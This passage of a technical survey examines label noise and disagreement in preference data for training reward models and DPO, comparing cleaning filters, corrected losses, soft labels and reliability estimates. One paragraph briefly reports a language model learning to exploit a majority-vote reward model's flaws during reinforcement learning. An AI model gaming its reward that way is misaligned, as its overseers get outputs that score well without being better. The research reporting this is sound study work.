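Pan and colleagues argue that most label-noise methods assume class-conditional noise and so miss the main pattern in preference data, where complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement. If $\rho(x)$ is the probability that input $x$ has a wrong label, the expected training loss on that input is

$$(1-\rho(x)) \times \text{loss against the true label} + \rho(x) \times \text{loss against a wrong label}$$

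Training on an input with a high error rate $\rho(x)$ mostly teaches the model the error. A method that assumes the same rate for every input in a class corrects the easy inputs too much and the hard ones too little. Wang and colleagues also tried traditional noise methods and, for this reason, considered them unsuitable for preferences.

The class-conditional assumption is even more restrictive for pairs than for ordinary classes. The two classes are "the first response is better" and "the second is better", and swapping the responses turns one into the other. Unless annotators favour a position, both classes have the same flip rate, so the transition matrix reduces to a single rate for the whole dataset.

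A detector that identifies hard pairs may still not identify which of their labels are wrong. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with a flip rate of 5%, and half are hard, with a flip rate of 45%. The overall flip rate is 25%, and the hard half contains 90% of the errors. But if the developer deletes that half, 55% of the deleted labels are correct.

The proposed alternative, SelectiveRM, matches recorded labels to the reward model's current predictions. Matching example $i$ to the prediction for example $j$ costs

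$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j)$$

where $z$ is a vector representing the text, $r_i$ the recorded label, $\hat r_j$ the prediction and $\ell$ the loss between them. A match is cheap if the texts are similar and the label fits the prediction. The method finds the cheapest set of matches that covers a chosen share of the data and ignores the rest during that training step. Like Docta, it relies on similar texts having similar correct labels.

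Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM on the three datasets with low estimated noise, after deliberately flipping some labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it reduced the mean squared error on unmodified test labels from 0.089 with ordinary training to 0.057, and it also beat 15 other noise-handling methods. This is good evidence that SelectiveRM can ignore artificial errors, but those don't include real disagreement between people. If seven of ten people label a text unsafe and the model predicts 0.7, the three "safe" labels are farthest from the prediction, so the method would drop them first.

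The method also takes the share of data to ignore from Cleanlab's noise estimate. It therefore relies on the class-conditional assumption to decide how many examples to ignore, but not to choose which ones.

### Errors, close calls and minority preferences

To check the reward-gap detector, Wang and colleagues sorted HH-RLHF's validation pairs by average gap, divided them into groups of 500, and measured how often GPT-4 agreed with the original labels. It agreed with 95.6% of labels in the group with the highest gaps, 54.4% in the group nearest zero, and 16.4% in the group with the lowest gaps. The responses in pairs near zero seem to be similar in quality, while many labels in the lowest group may be wrong, as in the study-tips example.

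Wang and colleagues also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. Flipping the labels in the two lowest tenths raised accuracy, which they see as confirmation that these labels were wrong.

A minority with consistent preferences would produce the same result, even if nobody made a labelling mistake. Suppose 70% of people prefer the more detailed response in every pair, and the reward models learn to favour detail. The labels of the other 30% then get the lowest gaps. A model trained only on those labels learns to favour brevity and matches 30% of the validation labels. Flipping its training labels raises this to 70%.

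To find out why labels are unreliable, Yeh and colleagues had people re-annotate some of HH-RLHF, with the options "both are good" and "both are bad". The researchers attributed 37% of the disagreements among the new annotators to different thresholds for the same criterion, 29% to different criteria, 28% to subjective questions and only 2% to mislabelling. The 2% isn't the dataset's error rate, because if an original label were a plain mistake, the new annotators would mostly agree with one another and reject it.

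The "both are bad" pairs are a separate problem. In one, a user planning to rob a neighbour's house asked whether to go late at night, and both responses gave advice. The original annotator could not reject both. Neither label would be very informative, so flipping the label can't help, but deleting the pair might.

Two studies from 2026 had people check both the pairs that a filter removed and those it kept. In *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026), the pairs are transcripts of AI agents at work. The researchers told the agent to behave better in one transcript, for example by being friendlier, so the label was set in advance. Either of two language-model judges could veto a pair, and panels of three people compared 150 pairs without regard to the vetoes. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* kept a pair of grammar corrections only if three language-model judges agreed. Four people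 could choose either correction or "difficult", and three of them had to agree for a consensus. The table gives the number of pairs in each category. For the grammar study, the label is the judges' majority verdict.

| Pairs | Label right | Label wrong | No human consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent transcripts, kept | 88 | 16 | – |
| Agent transcripts, removed | 22 | 24 | – |
| Grammar corrections, kept | 24 | 7 | 19 |
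| Grammar corrections, removed | 11 | 8 | 31 |

Both filters raised the share of correct labels in the data, but about half the labels they removed were correct. Most of the removed grammar pairs were close calls on which people reached no consensus. In *PADMÉ*, nearly all the benefit came from the first judge. The second judge rejected ten more pairs, eight of which had correct labels. Neither dataset consists of ordinary human preference labels, so the proportions may differ in HH-RLHF.

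Flipping a set of labels improves it only if more than half of them are wrong. Of the 46 labels on the pairs that Chang and colleagues deleted, 22 were right. Flipping those labels instead would have made 24 right.

### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

Yeh and Li compared 13 cleaning methods in their benchmark, PrefCleanBench. Eight of them combine one of the four detectors already described (the reward gap, the judge and the two committee rules) with either removal or flipping. The other five use simple measures of the text. Two of these don't use the labels and keep 6,000 prompts, chosen for complexity or diversity according to topic tags. The other three measure how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response.

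The researchers applied each method to four datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. They first trained Llama3-8B to imitate the chosen responses, then trained it with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which makes chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones without using a separate reward model. Cleaning therefore affected both stages. For example, flipping a label also changed which response the model imitated.

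A reward model outside the committee scored the trained models' responses. The table shows the average rewards. They can be compared within a column but not between columns.

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
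| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Committee majority, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Committee majority, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous committee, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous committee, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Keep complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Keep diverse prompts | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |

Removing the pairs that a committee majority flagged gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. Among the five methods with both a removal and a flipping version, removal did better in 16 of 20 comparisons.

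Yeh and Li repeated the majority-removal experiment with four other language models, from 1 to 7 billion parameters. Average reward rose for all four models on both HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but for only two on UltraFeedback and only one on HelpSteer2, where the gain was 0.004. They also replaced DPO with seven other training algorithms, and majority removal raised average reward in 26 of 28 tests.

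Wang and colleagues had more success with flipping. They flipped the 10% of HH-RLHF labels with the lowest gaps, trained a reward model on the result and used that reward model for reinforcement learning. GPT-4 usually judged the final model's responses more harmless than those of a model trained without flipping, though most comparisons of helpfulness were ties. But in PrefCleanBench, flipping by reward gap lowered the average reward on HH-RLHF from 6.00 to 5.25. The training methods and measures differ, so the two results don't directly conflict. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses flipping to build trusted sets of 256 and 512 pairs, and flips a label only if three language models all reject it.

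### Did removal work by deleting errors?

If most flagged labels were wrong, flipping them should have worked at least as well as removal, because it would have corrected the errors and kept more data. Yeh and Li examined 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the committee majority had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a greeting, a vague question or a request for product descriptions with no product information. Some of the flagged labels were correct, so flipping them introduced errors. Removal may have helped mainly by deleting bad prompts.

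The results for prompt selection support this. On HH-RLHF, keeping only complex prompts, without using the labels, raised the average reward to 6.72. GPT-4o judged the resulting model's responses to be as good as or better than those of the model trained on uncleaned data 76% of the time, compared with 70.5% for majority removal. On PKU-SafeRLHF the figures were 78% and 77%. With 200 test prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about three points, so these differences are too small to rank the methods.

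The amount of training is another possible explanation. Training on six thousand prompts, less than 4% of HH-RLHF, cuts DPO from about 2,500 steps to 94. Every removal method shortens training somewhat, while flipping labels does not. None of the 13 methods deletes pairs at random, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of choosing the right pairs from the effect of training on fewer pairs. That comparison matters because in Sweeney's MNLI experiment, random deletion caused most of the change that the filters seemed to have caused.

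Removing contradictory labels also makes the remaining labels more one-sided, which inflates reward gaps as a unanimity filter does. The language model may then move further towards the responses most people prefer, which can raise its average reward even if none of the deleted labels was wrong. Yeh and Li used the same penalty for moving away from the starting model in every DPO run. Training on the uncleaned data with a weaker penalty would show how much of the gain comes from moving further from the starting model.

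Reward models both cleaned the data and graded the results, which may have favoured the committee. Yeh and Li used a grader from outside the committee and repeated the grading with two others. One of those two comes from the same developer as a committee member and uses the same method, so it is not very independent. With that grader, majority removal scored slightly below no cleaning on UltraFeedback. Shared preferences between the committee and the graders can't explain all the results, because flipping also makes the labels match the committee's preferences, yet it raised the reward only on HH-RLHF. GPT-4o also both cleaned the data and graded the results, but the model trained on HH-RLHF after its removals matched or beat the model trained without cleaning in only 49% of GPT-4o's comparisons.

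GPT-4o's grades are also easy to misread because ties count as successes. If two equally good models tie on 20% of prompts, each has a "win-tie rate" of 60%, so a rate slightly above 50% doesn't show improvement. Yeh and Li compared GPT-4o's grades with human ones on 50 HH-RLHF prompts and found high agreement. This supports using GPT-4o as a grader but doesn't show that the deleted labels were wrong.

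### Results that don't fit

The unanimity rule's result on PKU-SafeRLHF is hard to reconcile with any of these explanations. Any pair that all six reward models reject is also rejected by a majority, so unanimous removal deletes a subset of the pairs that majority removal deletes. Yet unanimous removal lowered the average reward from 6.32 to 3.27, while majority removal raised it to 8.48. For both effects to come from the deleted pairs, the unanimously rejected pairs would have to help training a lot, and the pairs rejected by only four or five models would have to hurt it even more.

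The committee's two flipping variants scored 3.20 and 3.18 on the same dataset, almost the same as unanimous removal, although the three methods change the data in different ways. I would expect such similar scores if something other than the cleaning differed between these runs and the rest. The additional graders found the same drop, so the first grader isn't the cause. The benchmark gives one score per setting, without a range across repeated runs, so I would repeat these three runs before drawing conclusions about flipping from the drop to 3.18.

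Yeh and Li attribute the committee's advantage over the single judge to pairs in which both responses are harmful. They argue that a judge forced to choose would keep about half of these pairs, while mixed votes from a committee make removal more likely. But if the six votes were independent coin tosses, at least four would go against the label only 34% of the time. In that case the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than the judge, and its advantage would have to come from something else.

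The reward-gap detector has a further problem on UltraFeedback, as the average rewards at different removal rates show.

| Share removed | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| 10% | 6.14 | 3.99 | 6.00 | 5.66 |
| 20% | 5.93 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| 30% | 6.33 | 3.84 | 5.88 | 6.40 |
| 40% | 6.06 | 3.73 | 5.87 | 6.54 |

On UltraFeedback, every increase in the share removed lowered the reward. GPT-4 labelled this dataset by scoring each response, so the labels may contain few slips, and the pairs with the lowest gaps may be mostly difficult but correctly labelled. On the other three datasets, the reward rose and fell without a clear pattern, which suggests that differences of a few tenths of a point between methods mean little. The committee's gains of 1.29 on HH-RLHF and 2.16 on PKU-SafeRLHF are much larger. The main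 comparison used the best of the four removal rates for each dataset, which favors the method.

Yeh and Li acknowledge that they can't measure how many errors a method finds, or how many correct labels it deletes, because no dataset in the benchmark has known correct labels. They also warn that automated cleaning can remove minority viewpoints. Such a loss would not show up in a benchmark that scores every model by average reward.

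### Exclusion rules in published datasets

Some developers remove disputed pairs before they publish a dataset, so anyone who cleans it again starts from data that has already lost them. At NVIDIA, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five people compare each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, so annotators had to pick a side unless they rejected both responses as invalid. The team then processed the scores as follows:

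1. For each pair, keep the three scores that are closest together.
2. Exclude the pair if these three differ by more than two points. This removed 10% of pairs.
3. Otherwise, average the three and round to the nearest whole number.
4. Exclude the pair if the result is zero. This applied to 22% of pairs.

For example, scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair is excluded. Scores of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to zero, so that pair is also excluded, although a majority vote would have kept it.

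The rule can also hide strong disagreement. If five people give scores of −3, −3, 2, 2 and 2, the three closest scores are identical, and the pair stays in the dataset with a clear preference for the second response. Two of the five thought the first response was much better, but their scores have no effect on the label.

Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the first two steps and to 0.878 after the last. Most of this rise follows automatically from discarding the scores that disagree. A reward model trained on the remaining 7,118 pairs, combined with the dataset's separate helpfulness ratings, scored 94.1% on RewardBench, the highest of more than 140 models at the time. This shows that the filtered data is good for identifying the better response, but RewardBench counts only whether that response gets the higher score,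 so it can't show whether the reward gaps are too large.

PrefCleanBench apparently used a version of this dataset from before the last step, which removed pairs with no overall winner. Its 9,125 pairs match the NVIDIA team's total before that removal. If PrefCleanBench did use that version, the most disputed pairs were already missing, but about 2,000 pairs with no overall winner remained. Any label on those would be close to arbitrary, so a filter could delete them without losing much information about which response is better.

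Developers can also publish disputed pairs separately. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026), a dataset of product comparisons, used judges from three families of language models, each of which could choose a product or declare a tie. The developers discarded 12,350 of the 23,000 pairs because all three judges declared a tie, and only 139 because judges chose different products. The judges therefore saw nearly all the excluded pairs as close calls. But they differed greatly in how readily they declared a tie. Among the published pairs, one judge chose a product in 92.7% of cases and another in 18.6%.

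The developers sorted the remaining 10,511 pairs by how many judges had made a choice. They kept the weakest group, 40% of the benchmark, as a separate tier. Every system they tested scored 20 to 26 points lower on that tier than on the pairs where all three judges chose the same product.

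## Keeping conflicting pairs with corrected losses and soft labels

A developer can keep every disputed pair and change the training loss instead. Corrected losses subtract the expected effect of wrong labels, and soft labels train the model to predict how the votes split.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Suppose annotators flip each label with a known probability $e$, below one half. Let $\ell(A)$ be the loss on a pair if its label is "A is better", and $\ell(B)$ the loss if its label is "B is better". The aim is to find corrected losses, $\tilde\ell(A)$ and $\tilde\ell(B)$, that equal the true losses on average despite the flips:

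$$(1-e)\,\tilde\ell(A) + e\,\tilde\ell(B) = \ell(A)$$
$$e\,\tilde\ell(A) + (1-e)\,\tilde\ell(B) = \ell(B)$$

Multiplying the first equation by $1-e$ and the second by $e$, then subtracting, removes $\tilde\ell(B)$. Since $(1-e)^2 - e^2 = 1-2e$, this leaves

$$\tilde\ell(A) = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell(A) - e\,\ell(B)}{1-2e}$$

With a flip rate of 10%, the corrected loss is 1.125 times the loss on the recorded label minus 0.125 times the loss on the opposite label. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) credits this result to Natarajan and colleagues, who published it in 2013 as the "method of unbiased estimators". The method's main practical drawback, noted in *Peer Loss Functions* (2019), is that the developer has to know the error rates.

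Training on the corrected loss is equivalent to replacing A's share of the votes, $q$, with $(q-e)/(1-2e)$, where $e$ is the assumed flip rate. In the earlier example of seven votes for A and three for B, $q = 0.7$, and an error in $e$ changes the share the model is trained to match.

| Assumed flip rate | Corrected share for A | Best-fitting reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 75% | 1.10 |
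| 20% | 83% | 1.61 |
| 25% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 30% | 100% | Infinite |
| 40% | 150% | None, because the loss falls without limit |

The agreement rate for helpfulness in BeaverTails implied a flip rate of 25% if every conflict was an error. If 30% of people really do prefer B, a developer who corrects the loss with that rate will train the reward model to predict that only 10% do, which exaggerates the gap between A and B much as a majority vote does.

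### Robust DPO

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) applies the correction to DPO, which treats $\beta \ln(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ as the reward of response $y$. The loss on a pair with reward gap $d$ in favour of the chosen response is therefore the usual $\ln(1+e^{-d})$. The loss on the opposite label is larger by exactly $d$, so the corrected loss simplifies to

$$\ln(1+e^{-d}) - \frac{e}{1-2e}\,d$$

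where the $e$ in the fraction is the flip rate. Ordinary DPO pushes the gap up with a force of $1-\sigma(d)$, which is never more than 1 and fades as the gap grows. As Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, also show, the correction adds a constant force of $e/(1-2e)$. That is 0.125 for a flip rate of 10%, 0.5 for 25%, 2 for 40% and 4.5 for 45%.

These constant forces should largely cancel when a correct label and a flipped one pull similar pairs in opposite directions. With limited data they cancel only roughly, and the remaining error grows as $e$ approaches one half. To estimate A's share as precisely as without flips, the developer needs at least $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels, or 25 times as many at $e = 40\%$ and 100 times at $e = 45\%$.

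The corrected loss also has no lower limit. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that it can be negative even when the original loss is always positive. If each pair has one label, a flexible enough model can keep lowering the loss by widening every gap in the direction of the recorded label, even when that label is wrong.

A common alternative, cDPO, adds a share of the opposite label's loss instead of subtracting it. With a flip rate of 10%, cDPO treats a single label for A as a soft label of 0.9, so the gap stops growing at 2.20. Robust DPO assumes the same flip rate but in effect treats the label as 1.125. Robust DPO is right on average over many labels, whereas cDPO limits how far any one label can move the model.

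*Provably Robust DPO* found that its method had significantly better win rates than DPO and cDPO, including when the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was trained and GPT-4 judged the results. It did not establish how the method compares with flipping suspect labels, which Wang and colleagues tried on HH-RLHF.

### SymPO and losses that need no flip rate

For some losses the flip rate doesn't matter. A loss is *symmetric* if its values for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant, $K$. The sigmoid loss is an example: it is $1/(1+e^{d})$ for a label favouring A and $1/(1+e^{-d})$ for a label favouring B, and these add up to 1. With a symmetric loss, flips change the average loss on a pair from $\ell$ to

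$$(1-e)\,\ell + e\,(K-\ell) = (1-2e)\,\ell + eK$$

This is the original loss scaled down and shifted by a constant, so the same rewards minimise it for any $e$ below one half. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) describes several such classification losses, but the result holds only when both classes have the same noise rate. This seriously limits its use for harm labels, because annotators may miss harmful texts more often than they flag harmless ones.

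Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, argue that the restriction does not apply to preference pairs. Their method, SymPO, is DPO with a symmetric loss. A pair's class is only the order of its responses, so swapping them changes the class but not what the reward model has to learn. Suppose the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and annotators label those pairs correctly but flip half of the labels on the rest. Randomly reordering the responses in each pair gives both classes a flip rate of $0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 10\%$.

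This averaging works if the order of the responses is unrelated to their content. One of the paper's examples seems to violate that condition, because its annotators favour GPT-4's responses over an older model's regardless of quality. A reward model can recognise GPT-4's style, and reordering the responses still leaves the errors concentrated on the pairs where the older model did better. If annotators always chose GPT-4's response, every label on those pairs would be wrong, and no loss could recover the right answer.

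Nishimori and colleagues prove that SymPO leads to *policy improvement*, meaning that the trained model's responses have a higher average true reward than the reference policy's. They first show that minimising a standard symmetric loss gives the higher reward to whichever response most people prefer, so the learned rewards are in the right order. They then show that any rewards in the right order shift probability from worse responses to better ones, which raises the average true reward.

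The proof assumes unlimited data covering every pair, flip rates below one half that are constant across pairs, and a majority that always prefers the response with the higher true reward. The last assumption rules out Condorcet cycles. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real flip rates probably vary, because similar responses are easier to confuse.

The guarantee is also modest, since it covers only improvement on the model's starting point and doesn't ensure that the model ends up close to the best possible one. The SymPO paper notes that symmetric losses recover the order of the rewards but not their size. If 70% of people prefer A, the average sigmoid loss is $0.3 + 0.4/(1+e^{d})$, where $d$ is A's reward minus B's, and this loss keeps falling as $d$ grows. So SymPO can keep all ten labels on a pair and still push the gap towards infinity, as training on the majority vote does.

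One test used pairs of handwritten digits in which the larger digit usually won. Flipping 40% of the labels reduced a reward model's accuracy from 89.8% to 58.3% with the ordinary loss and from 91.2% to 68.8% with the sigmoid loss. The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 pairs from each of two preference datasets, with and without random flips. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's response to a reference response.

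| Method | HH-RLHF, no added flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no added flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| cDPO | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| Robust DPO | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| SymPO, sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

Robust DPO did no better than ordinary DPO, although the researchers gave it the exact rate of added flips. SymPO did better, but at least half of its lead over DPO when 40% of labels were flipped was already there without any added flips. The original labels may contain errors that SymPO's sigmoid loss handles well, or the loss may help for some other reason.

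### Telling careless errors from close calls

A flip rate is harder to estimate for preferences than for photographs because the Bradley-Terry model already predicts disagreement. With a flip rate of $e$, the share of labels that favour the worse response is

$$e + (1-2e)\,\sigma(-d)$$

The table shows this share with and without a flip rate of 10%. The last column gives the gap a reward model would learn from the flipped labels if the developer assumed no flips.

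| True reward gap | Minority labels, no flips | Minority labels, 10% flips | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 31.5% | 0.78 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 19.5% | 1.42 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 13.8% | 1.83 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.14 |
| 8 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 2.19 |

Flipped labels hardly matter on close pairs and are almost impossible to detect there. A minority share of 31.5% could come from careless annotators at a gap of 1 or careful ones at a gap of 0.78. At a gap of 5, careful annotators would almost never choose the worse response, so nearly all of a 10.5% minority share must be errors. Therefore, only pairs with an obvious winner can show whether annotators disagree because of carelessness or because the choice is close.

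Liu and Tao (2014) develop a classical counterpart to this idea in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*. They show that the flip rate can't exceed the probability of the wrong label on any input, and that it equals that probability on inputs whose correct class is certain. Such inputs are easy to find in many classification problems, but the developer may have to write them for preference data.

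For example, the developer could slip in pairs where one response answers the question and the other is about something else. If annotators choose the irrelevant response in 50 of 500 judgements, the flip rate is about 10%, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The developer has to identify the better response without using the annotators' votes or a reward model trained on them, since either would make the test circular. The better response also has to be obvious to people with different tastes, which rules out pairs that differ only in length or tone.

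The result is only a lower bound on the error rate for harder pairs, because someone who never chooses an irrelevant answer may still miss a dosage error. But this measured bound is safer to use in robust DPO than an error rate derived from the agreement rate, which counts every close call and difference in taste as a mistake.

Prompts with three or more responses provide another clue, because reward gaps should add up. If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, A should beat C by 4. With 10% flips, the learned gaps would be 1.42, 1.42 and 2.05, but the first two sum to 2.84. This clue, too, depends on having at least one pair with a clear winner. Xing's work on attention also shows that gaps can fail to add up without any flips if some differences are easier to notice than others.

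### Soft labels against majority votes

Developers with several votes per pair can train on the vote shares as soft labels instead of estimating a flip rate. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared soft labels with majority votes on four datasets with natural disagreement: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, where most pairs have a clear winner, and on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences.

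The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two of the training sets. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

| Training data | Labels | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Soft | 71.7% | 0.209 | 59.3% | 0.236 |
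| MultiPref | Majority | 75.9% | 0.194 | 57.1% | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | Soft | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| HelpSteer3 | Majority | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |

Soft labels gave better-calibrated predictions of people's preferences, as predicted by the theory comparing training on all labels with training on majority votes. On PPE-P, both majority-vote models had a worse Brier score than a model that always predicts 50%. So did the soft-label model trained on HelpSteer3, so soft labels reduced over-confidence without eliminating it. Neither kind of label was consistently more accurate. Of the models trained on MultiPref, the majority-vote model had better accuracy and a better Brier score on RewardBench, probably because confident predictions score well when the winner is clear.

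The difference mattered more when Fang and colleagues used the reward models trained on MultiPref for reinforcement learning. The majority-vote model's benefits quickly deteriorated because the language model learned to exploit the reward model's flaws. The two kinds of label had performed about equally in a simpler test, where the reward models only chose the best of several responses. A separate public reward model graded the responses in both tests, so the results don't show what people would have thought of them.

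A soft label can express disagreement only by shrinking the reward gap. Two mediocre answers and two divisive ones can both end up with a gap near zero. A *variance-aware* reward model gives each response a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, which describes how much its value varies between people. The probability that a person prefers A is then

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

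where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons alone can't fix the scale. In the experiments, this model performed about as well as the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two *anchor* labels per response, which record whether its value exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2, and a response exceeds them with probabilities of 84% and 50%. The mean is then 1 standard deviation above the low threshold and equal to the high one, so the mean and standard deviation are both 2. If the probabilities were 98% and 50%, the mean would still be 2 but the standard deviation would be about 1, making the response less divisive.

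With anchors from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, RewardBench accuracy after training on MultiPref rose to 80.4%, but PPE-P accuracy was 58.2%, slightly below the soft-label model's 59.3%. The anchors came from a reward model or a language-model judge, and the researchers turned a single score per response into both labels, so the learned standard deviation may partly reflect how predictable those scores are rather than how much people differ. Anchors from several annotators per response would avoid this problem.

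### Graded preferences

Some datasets record how much better the chosen response is, which helps identify close calls even when each pair has only one annotator. Developers have often assigned numbers to these grades by hand. One method increases the required reward gap by 3, 2, 1 or 0 depending on the grade, and another converts the four grades to soft labels of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn the numbers from the data with *ordinal regression*. Their model divides the range of possible reward gaps with thresholds, $\zeta_k$, and gives the probability of a grade at or below level $k$ as $\sigma(\zeta_k - d)$. Suppose there are five grades, with thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. For a true gap of 1 in favour of A, the model predicts these answers:

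| Grade | Probability |
|---|---|
| A much better | 27% |
| A slightly better | 35% |
| About equal | 20% |
| B slightly better | 13% |
| B much better | 5% |

A vote of "B slightly better" is therefore ordinary disagreement, while "B much better" is more likely to be a slip or a sign of different tastes. With a gap of 5, the model predicts "B much better" less than 0.1% of the time. Deleting every vote for B would treat both kinds of vote the same.

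Afsharrad and colleagues report that ordinal regression matched or beat the hand-set methods across tests of chat, reasoning and safety, and predicted held-out grades to within one level about 85% of the time. They also prove that if some set of rewards and thresholds fits every grade, training has no finite solution unless the developer penalises large values. Conflicting grades prevent a perfect fit, just as three votes for B kept the gap finite in the earlier example. However, all annotators share the same thresholds, so someone who says "much better" freely will appear to have stronger preferences.

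### Estimating the reliability of labels and annotators

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, estimate the flip rate during training. Their method, also known as RE-PO, assumes that there is one collective preference and that each annotator reports it correctly with probability $\eta$. If the model currently gives the recorded preference a probability of $p$, the label is correct with probability

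$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

Training then uses $w$ as a soft label, which extends the reasoning behind the obvious-pair test to every label. The average of an annotator's $w$ values becomes the new estimate of $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.9$, a label for the less popular response in a 70/30 pair has $p = 0.3$ and $w = 0.79$, so it keeps most of its influence. A label against the obvious winner at a gap of 5 has $w = 0.06$, so training mostly treats it as flipped.

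Cao and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the annotator's true reliability from any starting value between 0 and 1, if the model's probabilities are already correct and the pairs aren't all evenly split. But the model has to learn those probabilities from the same labels. It can fit an 80/20 split perfectly with $\eta = 1$ and a gap of 1.39, with $\eta = 0.9$ and a gap of 1.95, or with $\eta = 0.8$ and an infinite gap.

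The main experiments used unaltered labels on responses to UltraFeedback prompts. Reward models apparently supplied these labels (one dataset is named after ArmoRM, a public reward model), so the experiments provide little evidence about human disagreement. The data didn't identify annotators, and the researchers estimated a single reliability for each dataset. RE-PO raised a Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic benchmark, from 28.5% with DPO to 35.5%. It also improved results with three other training methods and with a Llama model.

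The Mistral gain was smaller when the reliability estimate started at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 instead of 0.9, with the win rate falling to about 31%. The starting value makes no difference in the theorem, so the theorem's conditions probably didn't hold in practice. When Cao and colleagues artificially flipped labels in copies of UltraFeedback, the estimated reliability closely followed how often the labels agreed with GPT-4o's.

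Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use several votes per pair. Their method, RGPO, runs the Dawid-Skene algorithm with three possible answers: A, B or a tie. It drops the pairs whose most probable answer is a tie and gives each remaining pair a single label. It then calculates a consistency score, $s$, which is 1 if everyone who chose a side agreed and 0 if the votes, weighted by reliability, split evenly. The weight of the pair in training is

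$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(s/\lambda) + 1\right)$$

where the developer chooses $\lambda$. The aim is to stop a 3-to-2 vote from counting as much as a 5-to-0 vote. However, the formula never gives a weight below one half, so a unanimous pair can count at most twice as much as a divided one. With equally reliable annotators and $\lambda = 1$, the weights are 0.51 for a 3-to-2 vote and 0.88 for a 5-to-0 vote. Huang and colleagues write that a small $\lambda$ strongly favours agreed pairs, but with $\lambda = 0.01$ both weights are almost exactly 1.

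A lower weight also changes only how fast the model learns from a pair, not what it learns. RGPO still records a single winner for the 3-to-2 pair and pushes its gap upwards without limit, whereas a soft label of 0.6 would stop the gap at 0.41. Huang and colleagues say their reliability scores account for the difficulty of pairs. However, Dawid-Skene assumes that an annotator's errors depend only on the correct answer, although the tie category may absorb some hard pairs. Huang and colleagues report better results than standard training methods on data with several annotators per pair, and say the aim is to focus on examples where people strongly agree.

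### A flip probability for each pair

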